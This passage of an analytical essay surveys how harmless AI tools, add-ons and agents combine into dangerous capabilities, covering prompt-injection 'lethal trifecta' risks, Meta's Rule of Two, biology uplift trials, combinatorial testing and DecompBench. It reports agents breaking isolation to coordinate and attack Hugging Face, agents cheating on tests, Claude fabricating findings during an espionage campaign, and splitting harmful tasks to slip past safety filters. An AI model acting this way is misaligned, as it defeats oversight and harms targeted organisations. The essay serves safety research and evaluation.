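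Willison lists 14 products in which researchers found this kind of flaw between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. He adds three more from the weeks before the post. The companies fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the outside channel.

A company can't do this for an agent that users assemble themselves from several suppliers' tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, encourages people to combine tools this way. One tool may also supply more than one of the permissions. An email tool gives access to private messages and exposes the agent to untrusted text, since anyone can email its owner. GitHub's official MCP tool supplied all three permissions, because it could read public reports filed by strangers, read private code and publish changes. Testing each tool separately could have caught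 that one, but not a set of tools that each supply one permission.

Tools that could supply part of such a set are common. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the protocol, and found that 370 (27.2%) had at least one tool that could contribute to this kind of data theft. The figure counts servers with any such tool, so it doesn't measure how many users have a complete set.

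Some companies sell filters that they claim catch 95% of prompt injections. Willison considers that a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts. Willison advises people who mix tools to avoid the three-way combination completely.

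### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) develops this advice into a design rule. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

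If a task needs all three properties, the agent shouldn't act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's outside channel because it includes actions such as deleting a file or making a purchase, so the rule also covers attacks that don't steal data.

Meta's main example is an assistant that reads and answers email. Its developer could block untrusted input by letting it read messages only from trusted senders, or remove its access to private data by running it in a test environment without a real inbox. The developer could also restrict its outgoing messages by letting it write only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft. Each option has a drawback. For example, an assistant that ignores strangers can't answer an enquiry from a new customer.

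Meta also allows an agent's permissions to change partway through a session. For example, an agent might browse the web first and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Spera's model leaves out this kind of restriction.

Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. For instance, if an agent reads public comments and edits a public web page, an attacker could post a comment that makes it vandalise the page.

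Meta says the rule protects against the most severe consequences of prompt injection, but that following it is not sufficient for security. An agent can make a damaging mistake without any attacker, and a user may approve an action without reading it. The rule is therefore a good reason to avoid combining all three properties, but it gives little assurance that any particular two of them are safe together.

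### Add-ons and skills

Many agents gain permissions through add-ons, which are installable packages of instructions and code. Vendors call them "agent skills", but a skill in the ordinary sense is something the model can do, such as writing a clear email. An add-on for a mailbox might tell the agent how to sort messages and supply code that sends them. Installing it doesn't change the model's parameters, but it can change what the model can affect with the skills it already has.

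An agent that runs all its add-ons in one session has their combined permissions, but most security scanners examine one add-on at a time. Wang and colleagues built a system called SkillReact to measure how much those scanners miss.

### From 1,520 add-ons to 4% of pairs

The researchers tried to download all 5,128 add-ons that their program found on ClawHub, a public registry, but obtained only 1,520. They later retried 286 of the failed downloads and retrieved 269, which suggests that faults in their own software caused many of the failures. They did not check the other failed downloads, so the sample may not represent the whole registry.

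SkillReact searches each add-on's code and documentation for signs of eight permissions, including reading files, sending data to outside servers, using passwords or other credentials, and starting programs. Wang and colleagues defined ten forbidden combinations of these permissions. For example, reading files and sending data out together count as a possible route for data theft. An add-on passes if its own permissions don't include a forbidden combination. SkillReact then flags any pair of passing add-ons whose combined permissions include one.

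The main figures follow from each other like this:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add-ons that pass alone | 1,520 − 869 that fail | 651 |
| Possible pairs of them | 651 × 650 ÷ 2 | 211,575 |
| Share of pairs flagged | 47,075 ÷ 211,575 | 22.25% |
| Share of matches judged real | weighted audit of 200 matches | 18.2% |
| Estimated number of real matches | 78,878 × 18.2% | about 14,356 |
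| Estimated share of pairs that are risky | 22.25% × 18.2% | 4.05% |

A match is one forbidden combination completed by one pair. There are more matches than flagged pairs because one pair can complete several combinations.

The first three results are exact counts, but they depend on the ten combinations and on a crude search. For example, the search can mistake the phrase "no API keys needed" in an add-on's documentation for a sign that the add-on uses credentials. On a sample of 50 add-ons, the search agreed only slightly better than chance with an AI model that had read them. It was most reliable at detecting add-ons that send data out. Agreement was close to chance for reading files, the other half of the most common forbidden combination.

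Wang and colleagues therefore treat 22.25% as an upper limit on what their scanner can find, but the true share of risky pairs could be higher. The search can miss permissions, and its false alarms make some harmless add-ons fail when checked individually, which removes them before any pairs are formed.

To estimate how many matches were real, the researchers drew 20 at random for each of the ten combinations. Two AI models gave opinions on each match, and a person made the final decision, judging 39 of the 200 to be real. Weighting each combination by how often it occurs gives an estimate that 18.2% of all matches were real, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

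That interval doesn't capture every source of error. One person judged all 200 matches after seeing the AI models' verdicts. The person never overruled the models in the 159 cases where the models agreed with each other, either because the models were right or because their verdicts influenced the person. The result also depends heavily on data theft, which accounts for 43% of all matches. Only 2 of the 20 data theft matches sampled were real, and two more real ones would have raised the overall figure from 18.2% to about 22.5%.

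Wang and colleagues assume that a pair's matches are either all real or all false, but the 4.05% also requires real and false pairs to have the same number of matches on average. This is because the audit measured matches rather than pairs. If one real pair has three matches and one false pair has one, their assumption holds, yet three quarters of the matches are real and only half of the pairs are.

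They acknowledge that real risks may be concentrated in pairs with several matches, which would put the true share below 4%. If each risky pair had three real matches, the estimated 14,356 real matches would come from about 2.3% of pairs. With one match each, the share would be 6.78%, the highest value compatible with that estimate. A few per cent is a reasonable estimate, but the evidence gives little support for precision to two decimal places.

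Even a few per cent could matter, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of add-ons. Someone who installed ten of the add-ons that passed, chosen at random, would have 45 pairs, and at 4.05% nearly two would be risky on average. But people don't install add-ons at random, and the estimate covers all possible pairs, not just those people use together. It also leaves out dangers that need three add-ons.

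### What an agent can reach and what it will do

A risky pair of add-ons makes a harmful action possible, but the agent still has to take it. Wang and colleagues tested whether models would do so by directly asking them to download and run a program, with real pairs of add-ons installed and user approval prompts turned off. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands for both steps in all nine trials. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. The researchers recorded the commands but not whether the downloads succeeded.

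These trials can't show whether the add-ons caused the behaviour, so the researchers ran a control with six models from other companies. They changed only the add-ons described in the prompt and collected three replies from each model in each condition.

| Add-ons described to the model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One member of the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other member | 11 of 18 |
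| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

The risky pair can't explain the harmful replies here, because the models complied at least as often without it. They complied most often with no add-ons, and the reason is unclear. Part of the gap may be chance, since each condition had only 18 replies.

The control tested only whether a risky pair of add-ons makes a model more willing to do something harmful, and it showed no sign of this. Without add-ons, 17 of 18 replies already complied, so add-ons had almost no room to increase compliance, and the unrelated pair is the fairer comparison. The models also had no working tools, so the add-ons could not make any new action available. The control therefore did not test whether a risky pair makes a willing model more capable.

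*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested that second possibility in simulated environments. In 150 cases, one add-on could find a target, such as a file or a device, and another could act on it. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent acted on the target it had found. Across nine models, agents did this in none of the trials with only the finding add-on, 1.4% of those with only the acting add-on, and 33.6% of those with both add-ons and a neutrally worded task.

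The figures for single add-ons are low partly because the scoring required both finding and acting, which one add-on could hardly do. The differences between models are more informative. With both add-ons and the neutral wording, DeepSeek-V4 caused the harmful result in 91.5% of trials, GPT-5.5 in 48.1%, GPT-5.4 in 4.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 in none.

Xie and colleagues write the risk of a sequence of actions as r = a × q, where a is the probability that the agent follows the sequence and q is the probability that following it causes the harm. If the agent lacks a necessary permission, q is zero and so is the risk, whatever the value of a. If it has every permission, as Opus 4.5 did, the risk can still be close to zero because a is close to zero. This fits Wang and colleagues' distinction between the actions an agent can reach and those it takes.

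However, another experiment by Xie and colleagues shows that add-ons can also affect a model's willingness to take harmful actions. They asked five models to install harmful software, with and without a favourable assessment from a security-review add-on. The average installation rate was 1.1% without the assessment and 83.9% with it. Opus 4.5, which had almost never caused the harmful result in the other experiment, went from 0% to 100%. A model's caution in one situation is therefore a poor guide to its caution in another, especially when an add-on's output presents the action as safe.

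This experiment is a less clear case of composition than the trifecta. A security review that endorses harmful software is itself wrong, so testing the reviewing component alone for accuracy could find the fault. The experiment is better evidence that agents trust their add-ons too readily than that two add-ons with no faults of their own become dangerous together.

### General ability from many limited agents

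Permissions and skills can also be spread across several agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could first appear this way, with general ability arising from a network of agents that each fall well short of it. They call this the "patchwork" hypothesis and define AGI as a system that can do any task humans routinely do. Most safety research assumes instead that a single developer will build AGI as a single system, which the developer can then test.

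A group of agents can, for example, produce a financial report even if no member could do so alone. A coordinating agent asks one agent to search for news and company filings, another to extract the figures from them, and a third to run code that analyses the trends. The coordinating agent then writes up the results.

The researchers, from Google DeepMind, expect economic pressure to favour such groups. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses have reason to use cheaper specialised agents. Standards such as MCP and Agent2Agent make it easier for agents to find each other, exchange messages and pass on work. If connecting agents remains costly, the network will stay sparse and general ability will arrive later or not at all.

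A group's ability could grow gradually, or it could jump if someone introduced a program that was much better at dividing up tasks, even though no member had changed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking whether groups routinely solve tasks in a wide range of subjects that none of their members can solve alone. They also suggest watching for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily.

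The paper offers an argument and an example but no measurements. Part of the argument relied on the limits of single agents in 2025, when most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Single agents have since improved greatly, and GPT-6 Astra can break into a simulated company network without help. The limits of single agents are now a weaker reason to expect groups of agents to matter, though the argument from cost still applies.

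Differences in permissions are another reason, and they reveal a gap in the Rule of Two. Suppose one agent reads untrusted email and private files but can't communicate externally, while another browses the web freely but has no private data. Each satisfies the rule. If the email agent can pass text to the browsing agent, the two together have all three properties, and an attacker's instructions could send private files out through the browser. For a similar problem, Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents that run code should reach agents with access to data only through a monitored gateway.

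### Agents that pooled their work

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides direct evidence that agents can achieve more as a group, even when nobody intends them to work together. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cyber security test, each supposedly isolated from the others. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up work, and reached milestones that METR judged none could have reached alone. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

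Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also did not include all the communication between the agents they were studying. The exact counts are therefore less certain than the finding that the agents communicated and cooperated on a large scale.

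The finding meets part of the test that Tomašev and colleagues propose, because the group did things its members could not do alone. The agents worked on a narrow set of problems in one field, so the finding is not evidence of general ability. Their advantage also came largely from sharing results and dividing labour, rather than from combining different specialities. According to METR, some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to produce information for the others.

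It is also not clear that the agents were individually safe. Many had begun looking for ways to cheat on the test before they discovered each other, often because OpenAI had unintentionally given them an impossible task. Testing one agent on such a task might have revealed the tendency to cheat, but could not have shown how much further the agents would get by working together.

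## How much skill the person combining the parts must supply

The agents at OpenAI divided up the work themselves, but in most other cases a person has to do it. For example, researchers decided how to split the flawed-code tasks between two models, and an agent's owner decides which add-ons to install. This person has to split a project into parts, recognize which results are right and join them together. If only an expert can do that, harmless parts are of little use to anyone else.

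### The expertise objection

Sceptics argue that knowing how to divide a dangerous project into parts is most of the expertise it requires. Suppose someone renovating a house asks a model about paint, plaster and tiling, gets correct answers to every question, and then removes a wall that was holding up the ceiling, which collapses. They never asked about the wall because they didn't know that some walls carry weight. To ask all the right questions, they would have needed to know much of what a builder knows.

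A model's answers can also be wrong. An expert may notice that a mistaken instruction conflicts with other things they know, but a beginner has little to compare it with and carries on.

Hands-on skill is even harder to get from a model, because much of it is never written down. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological weapons, uses the term for unwritten details that people learn by watching someone else and then teach the same way. AI helps a great deal if the hard part of making a weapon is finding information, but less if it is carrying out physical procedures that depend on feel and judgement.

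A project with ten necessary steps fails if the person gets only nine right, and some steps may require manual skill. The history of biological weapons programmes gives this some support. Access to technology was seldom their main obstacle. They had more trouble building up practical knowledge and coordinating the work of scientists, engineers and managers.

Those who disagree usually accept most of this but deny that the person has to supply the missing expertise. The renovator could have described the whole job and asked the model what to check first. If models can answer questions and also plan a project, check the results and combine them, the person needs less skill with each generation of models.

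Some biosecurity researchers also think hands-on skill is a lower barrier than sceptics suggest. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques, such as measuring out liquids, in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a protocol and spot common faults takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only the foundational skills.

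*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that the necessary skills are easy to acquire, mostly on the evidence that many people have them. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer biological systems. Most of those people, however, had teachers and an equipped laboratory. The paper also describes a case closer to the threat, in which a Norwegian ultranationalist carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. But one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and making an explosive is different work from growing a virus.

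### Does combining help novices?

By early 2025, models were beating experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models would help beginners in a real laboratory.

The study's 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours a day on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out for themselves which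 materials to use. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
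| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The models made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome, but the trial couldn't estimate their effect precisely. The group with models succeeded 0.79 times as often as the group without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, a range that includes both a large reduction in success and more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

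Growing cells is the task where the models most plausibly helped. Participants with models also finished it about six days sooner. The tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect only a benefit, so a p-value of 0.059 is weaker evidence than the same value from a two-sided test.

In an analysis they designed after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models make a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical single task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one on a typical task is unlikely, at least with the models of the time.

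Those models are now well over a year old. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others of that generation, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial, and proposes running such trials every six months because a rigorous one takes longer than the days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

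The trial also left out much of the combiner's job. The organisers had already divided the project into tasks, set a goal for each, and provided the laboratory and materials. Participants also didn't have to join the separate results into one continuous piece of work. A beginner working alone would have to do all of this, so the real success rate could be lower still. But other conditions made the tasks harder than they would be in reality, because participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

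The results partly support both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, although Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard because laboratories normally teach it in person. That fits Jia and colleagues' view that beginners can learn basic techniques quickly. But few people in either group could do all three core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that watching someone do the work still matters.

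The failures could have come from poor practical skill, bad advice, or both. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them, which needs only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants with access to models as having ordered the right pieces. Only 12 of them finished the task, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

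Many of the 56, however, had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so about half of the people who ordered materials failed at a step that required no manual skill. Of those 29, 41% succeeded at the bench, compared with 21% of all 56. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so the others would probably have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with the right pieces and method.

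This supports the sceptics about 2025, because the models often gave wrong advice and the beginners didn't catch it. It is less reassuring about the present, because Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. They haven't repeated the trial with people, so it is unknown how much more a beginner would now achieve.

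Novices gain far more when a task is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. With models about as old as those in the laboratory trial, participants were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

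The beginners were poor at combining the parts, and the models often did better alone than the beginners did with them. In those cases, a participant who submitted a good model's answer unchanged would have scored higher than one who tried to improve on it.

Neither trial isolates the effect of combining models. Participants in both could consult several models and compare the answers, but no group was limited to one. The trials therefore measure what beginners gain from access to several models, but not how much of that gain a single model would have provided.

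Success in the laboratory also does not translate directly into danger. Before the results came out, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of participants with models would complete the core tasks, against 12% without. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit. They evidently expect other obstacles to remain after a beginner has learned the techniques.

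### Does it help experts?

Experts can supply skills that the beginners in these trials lacked. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who know a field ask more precise questions, notice wrong answers and know what to ask next. Experts also start closer to a dangerous level of ability, so a small gain for an expert may matter more than a large one for a beginner.

Developers' trials are consistent with this, though they tested only written work. In 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to plan the steps of creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. The model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic later found a significant effect with newer models. In a trial reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored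 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

There appears to be no published trial of experts in a laboratory. According to the post for METR, teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the work is new research instead of an established procedure. There is therefore the least evidence about the people whom combining the parts might help most.

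Logs from AI coding tools provide some evidence that criminals already split tasks into harmless-looking parts. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published a study of logs left on the machines of people who had used these tools for attacks, fraud and security research. Some users had divided risky work among several sessions or agents so that no single request revealed the overall purpose.

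The results depended largely on the skill of the person combining the parts. One person with little understanding of programming got a model to build a working tool for flooding websites with traffic, but struggled to fix or improve it. Another, who knew the bulk email business well, left nearly all the programming to AI and ended up with a large system that kept breaking down. Much of the AI's later work was repairing faults caused by its own earlier changes. At the other extreme, a skilled group designed a set of specialised agents that broke into real organisations without anyone supervising each step.

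The pattern matches the expertise objection, but the study can't measure how strong the pattern is. Talos judged people's skill partly from the same logs that showed what they had achieved, so anyone whose project went badly was likely to look unskilled. The logs also came from people who had carelessly left them behind. The study had no comparison group without AI. The amateur with the traffic tool was limited in what they could build, but might have built nothing without a model.

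### Can a model be the combiner?

In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, a model divided hacking tasks into parts itself. The best-documented real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

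Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that its model, Claude, did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Claude explored networks, found weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, and sorted stolen data by value. It also broke the attacks into smaller technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and gave them to other copies of itself.

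People picked the targets and built the system Claude worked in. They also decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into it, and what data to take. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Those figures measure the amount of work, not its difficulty. An experienced attacker might need only ten minutes to make a decision that a beginner couldn't make at all. Claude did much of the splitting and joining in this campaign, but people still had to check its results because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, including passwords that didn't work. Anthropic warns that less experienced groups may now be able to run attacks on this scale. The campaign can't show that, because the group behind it was well resourced and professionally coordinated.

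Models have since taken over more of the combining. GPT-6 Astra attacked networks unaided, and the OpenAI agents divided the work among themselves. In cyber security, the strongest models no longer need a person to combine the parts. But most people can use those models only with safeguards in place, so a criminal who relies on weaker ones may still need to supply some of the skill.

Agents are further behind in biology. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, tested seven models as agents that choose and run specialist software, such as protein-design programs. When a question described what the software should do, many of the models chose a suitable program about 80% of the time. All of them did worse when they had to work out from a realistic scenario which kind of program they needed. This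 harder task is much closer to dividing up a project, which sceptics consider the hardest skill.

The agents could also run two of the programs, but most did so inconsistently. They often failed because they mishandled data or made errors while working on their own. The researchers added biological detail to some of the instructions to imitate users with more expertise, but this didn't reliably help. The added detail mostly didn't address the mistakes the agents were making, so the result doesn't show that expertise no longer matters. The commercial models also refused many of the riskier tasks, so their scores partly reflect their safeguards.

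Feedback probably explains much of the difference between the two fields. An agent attacking a computer finds out within seconds whether a password works, and can correct its plan without asking anyone. An agent planning an experiment has to wait, often for days, while someone carries it out, and a failure may come from the plan or from the person's technique.

Automated laboratories could narrow that gap. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments on DNA and control the equipment that runs them. The person making a request doesn't need to know the techniques, but the laboratory still depends on the expertise of other people, who built it, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations didn't involve living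 cells.

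## Testing combinations before release

As models do more of the combining, users' lack of skill is less able to prevent harmless parts from being put together into something dangerous. Developers could look for dangerous combinations before release, but there are too many possible combinations to try one by one. A model with 100 skills has 4,950 possible pairs of skills, 161,700 sets of three and about 75 million sets of five.

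Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, took about 36 hours to run one AI agent through 253 multi-step tasks, or roughly 8.5 minutes per task. At that speed, one computer testing combinations of 100 skills would take about a month to test every pair once, more than two and a half years for every set of three, and over 1,200 years for every set of five.

More computers would shorten the testing, but the counts of combinations are also too low. Five skills can be used in 120 different orders, and adding ten tools to the 100 skills raises the number of sets of five from 75 million to 122 million. An attacker can also use other companies' models.

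### Covering every pair in a few runs

Engineers who test ordinary software have the same problem, and a good way to deal with it is to test every small combination of settings, such as every pair. A device with 20 inputs and ten possible settings for each has 100 billion billion combinations, but most of these don't matter if failures depend on only a few settings at a time. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when its altitude was set to zero metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing every pair of settings would have found this failure without testing every possible combination.

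*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compares 329 error reports from a NASA data system with earlier studies to find how many settings it takes to trigger a failure. Among 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw took four settings to trigger. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. *Our Research Program*, a web page from the US standards agency NIST, gives the same maximum of six across thousands of failure reports.

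These records cover only failures that somebody noticed and explained. The medical study excluded 233 of its 342 recalls because the reports lacked detail, and failures with complicated causes may be harder to explain. Testing pairs alone also doesn't reliably find 97% of faults. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) put the share between 50% and 97%, depending on the study.

The method needs few tests because each test sets all the inputs at once and so covers many pairs of settings. A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of settings for any t inputs appears at least once. The number t is the array's strength, so an array that covers all pairs has strength two. For the device with 20 inputs, 180 tests can cover all 19,000 pairs of settings. Covering every set of four takes about 20,000 tests, which is feasible if software generates and runs them.

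A small example uses the three permissions of the lethal trifecta, each of which a tester can switch on or off. There are eight combinations, but four runs cover every pair:

| Run | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

In any two columns, all four possibilities appear: both off, both on, and each one on without the other.

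The same pattern covers all 4,950 pairs of 100 switches in ten runs. The tester leaves everything off in the first run, then turns each switch on in five of the other nine, using a different set of five runs for each switch. There are 126 possible sets, enough for all 100 switches. Any two sets share at least one run, because two sets with no run in common would need ten runs, so every pair of switches is on together at least once. Because no two sets are the same, each switch in a pair is also on at some point while the other is off.

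### Why skills don't fit the method

The small array misses the data theft because an attacker needs all three permissions, and none of the four runs turns on all three. If the tester reversed every setting in the table, the new array would also cover every pair, but its first run would have everything on and could reveal the theft. Two arrays of the same strength can therefore give opposite results. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) warns that a fault may depend on more settings than the array covers, so testers usually add other methods, such as random tests.

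In Spera's model, danger comes only from what is present, so one run with everything switched on would be enough. Arrays help find failures that occur only when something, such as a safeguard, is switched off.

A more basic difficulty is that testers can't switch a language model's skills on and off separately. They can disconnect a mailbox, but they can't turn off planning and leave coding on. There is also no complete list of skills from which to build an array. A specialist told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the method is effective only if testers identify the inputs and their possible values. Tools, permissions and add-ons meet this condition much better than skills do.

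The order of events matters too, as in Meta's example of an agent that loses its connection before it opens internal systems. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events.

Their figures also come from accidental failures, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. If pairwise tests miss 3% of a device's faults, most users may never meet the rare settings that trigger them, but an attacker can search for those settings and use them repeatedly. The limit of six is therefore weak evidence about how many parts a harmful plan might have. When Kothamasu and colleagues had a model divide harmful tasks, it used three to nine parts, with an average of six, though it may have used more than it needed.

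Finally, a software tester usually knows the correct result in advance and can compare the program's output with it. Testers have no such result for a new combination of skills, so even if they ran the dangerous combination, they might not recognise that its output was useful for causing harm.

### Attempts to apply it to AI

*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) describes itself as the first research to adapt combinatorial testing to deep learning, the technology behind language models. Its software, DeepCT, tracked combinations of artificial neurons, the small computing units in these systems. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) warns that such tracking may require a lot of computation for large models.

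Later work applied the idea to safety tests for language models. *ASTRAL* (2025) varies the topic, writing style and persuasion technique of unsafe requests, and proposes using combinatorial methods to choose a manageable set of them. *RACC* (2026) measures how many pairs of safety-related concepts a set of test prompts activates together inside a model.

Both could help developers find unsafe requests that a model fails to refuse. But they test combinations of features within a request, not whether harmless skills or tools combine into a hazardous capability. SkillReact comes closer to testing that by checking pairs of add-ons, but it didn't run them.

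Covering arrays are still a sensible way to choose which tools, permissions and safeguards to test together, and combining them with a search for failures could make them more useful against an attacker. The 2018 study of self-driving cars used arrays to cover conditions with a few distinct values and a search to explore those that vary continuously. An AI developer could similarly use an array to choose a set of tools, then have testers or another model look for the most harmful result those tools allow.

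### Testing the outcome instead

With an end-to-end test, testers don't have to list most of the possible combinations. They set a goal, such as taking over a simulated company network, and let the model find its own combination of skills and tools. A single test can therefore reveal a combination that nobody thought of.

If the model succeeds, it has the necessary skills and can combine them under the conditions of the test. A failure is harder to interpret, because it could result from a refusal, weak elicitation or bad luck as well as from a lack of ability. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, ten attempts will probably all fail, and a developer would need 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

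Better elicitation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The UK's AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Testers who reuse a set-up that brought out the full ability of last year's model may therefore underestimate what a new one can do.

Testers also have to imagine the harmful outcome. A test of whether a model can take over a network provides little evidence about whether it can falsify a company's accounts. Testers can give a model open-ended tasks and watch for surprises, but they still have to recognize which ones are dangerous. They also need to repeat end-to-end tests, like component tests, when new tools or models become available.

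For biological weapons, nobody can responsibly test the real outcome, so researchers use harmless stand-ins or test the stages separately. Jin and colleagues point out that a regulator can't combine the results of existing tests into one estimate of risk, because the tests of knowledge, refusal and harmful output use different models, methods and scales.

Realistic tests can themselves be dangerous, because the tools and access that make a test more informative also increase the damage a model can do if it escapes. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the restrictions on its research systems in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cyber testing.

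### DecompBench: the same harm, whole and in parts

Developers often test safeguards by making a harmful request and checking whether the model refuses. DecompBench, a benchmark by Kothamasu and colleagues, measures how much such tests can miss. It contains 253 harmful tasks for agents in a simulated workplace with databases, shared files, code storage and chat. The tasks fall into eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records.

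The researchers first catalogued 335 actions that are harmless in isolation, such as querying a database or posting a message. They wrote 101 outlines of harmful plans by hand, then filled them in with actions from the catalogue to create the tasks. No single action was enough to complete a task.

Each agent attempted every task both as a whole harmful request and as a series of smaller requests that GPT-4o had produced from it. The researchers cleared the agent's memory between requests, as if each came from a different account, but kept the agent's changes to the simulated workplace.

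To check that the parts looked harmless, the researchers showed them separately to three AI safety filters, which judged about 97% of them harmless. Because each task had six parts on average, the remaining 3% could affect as many as 18% of the tasks.

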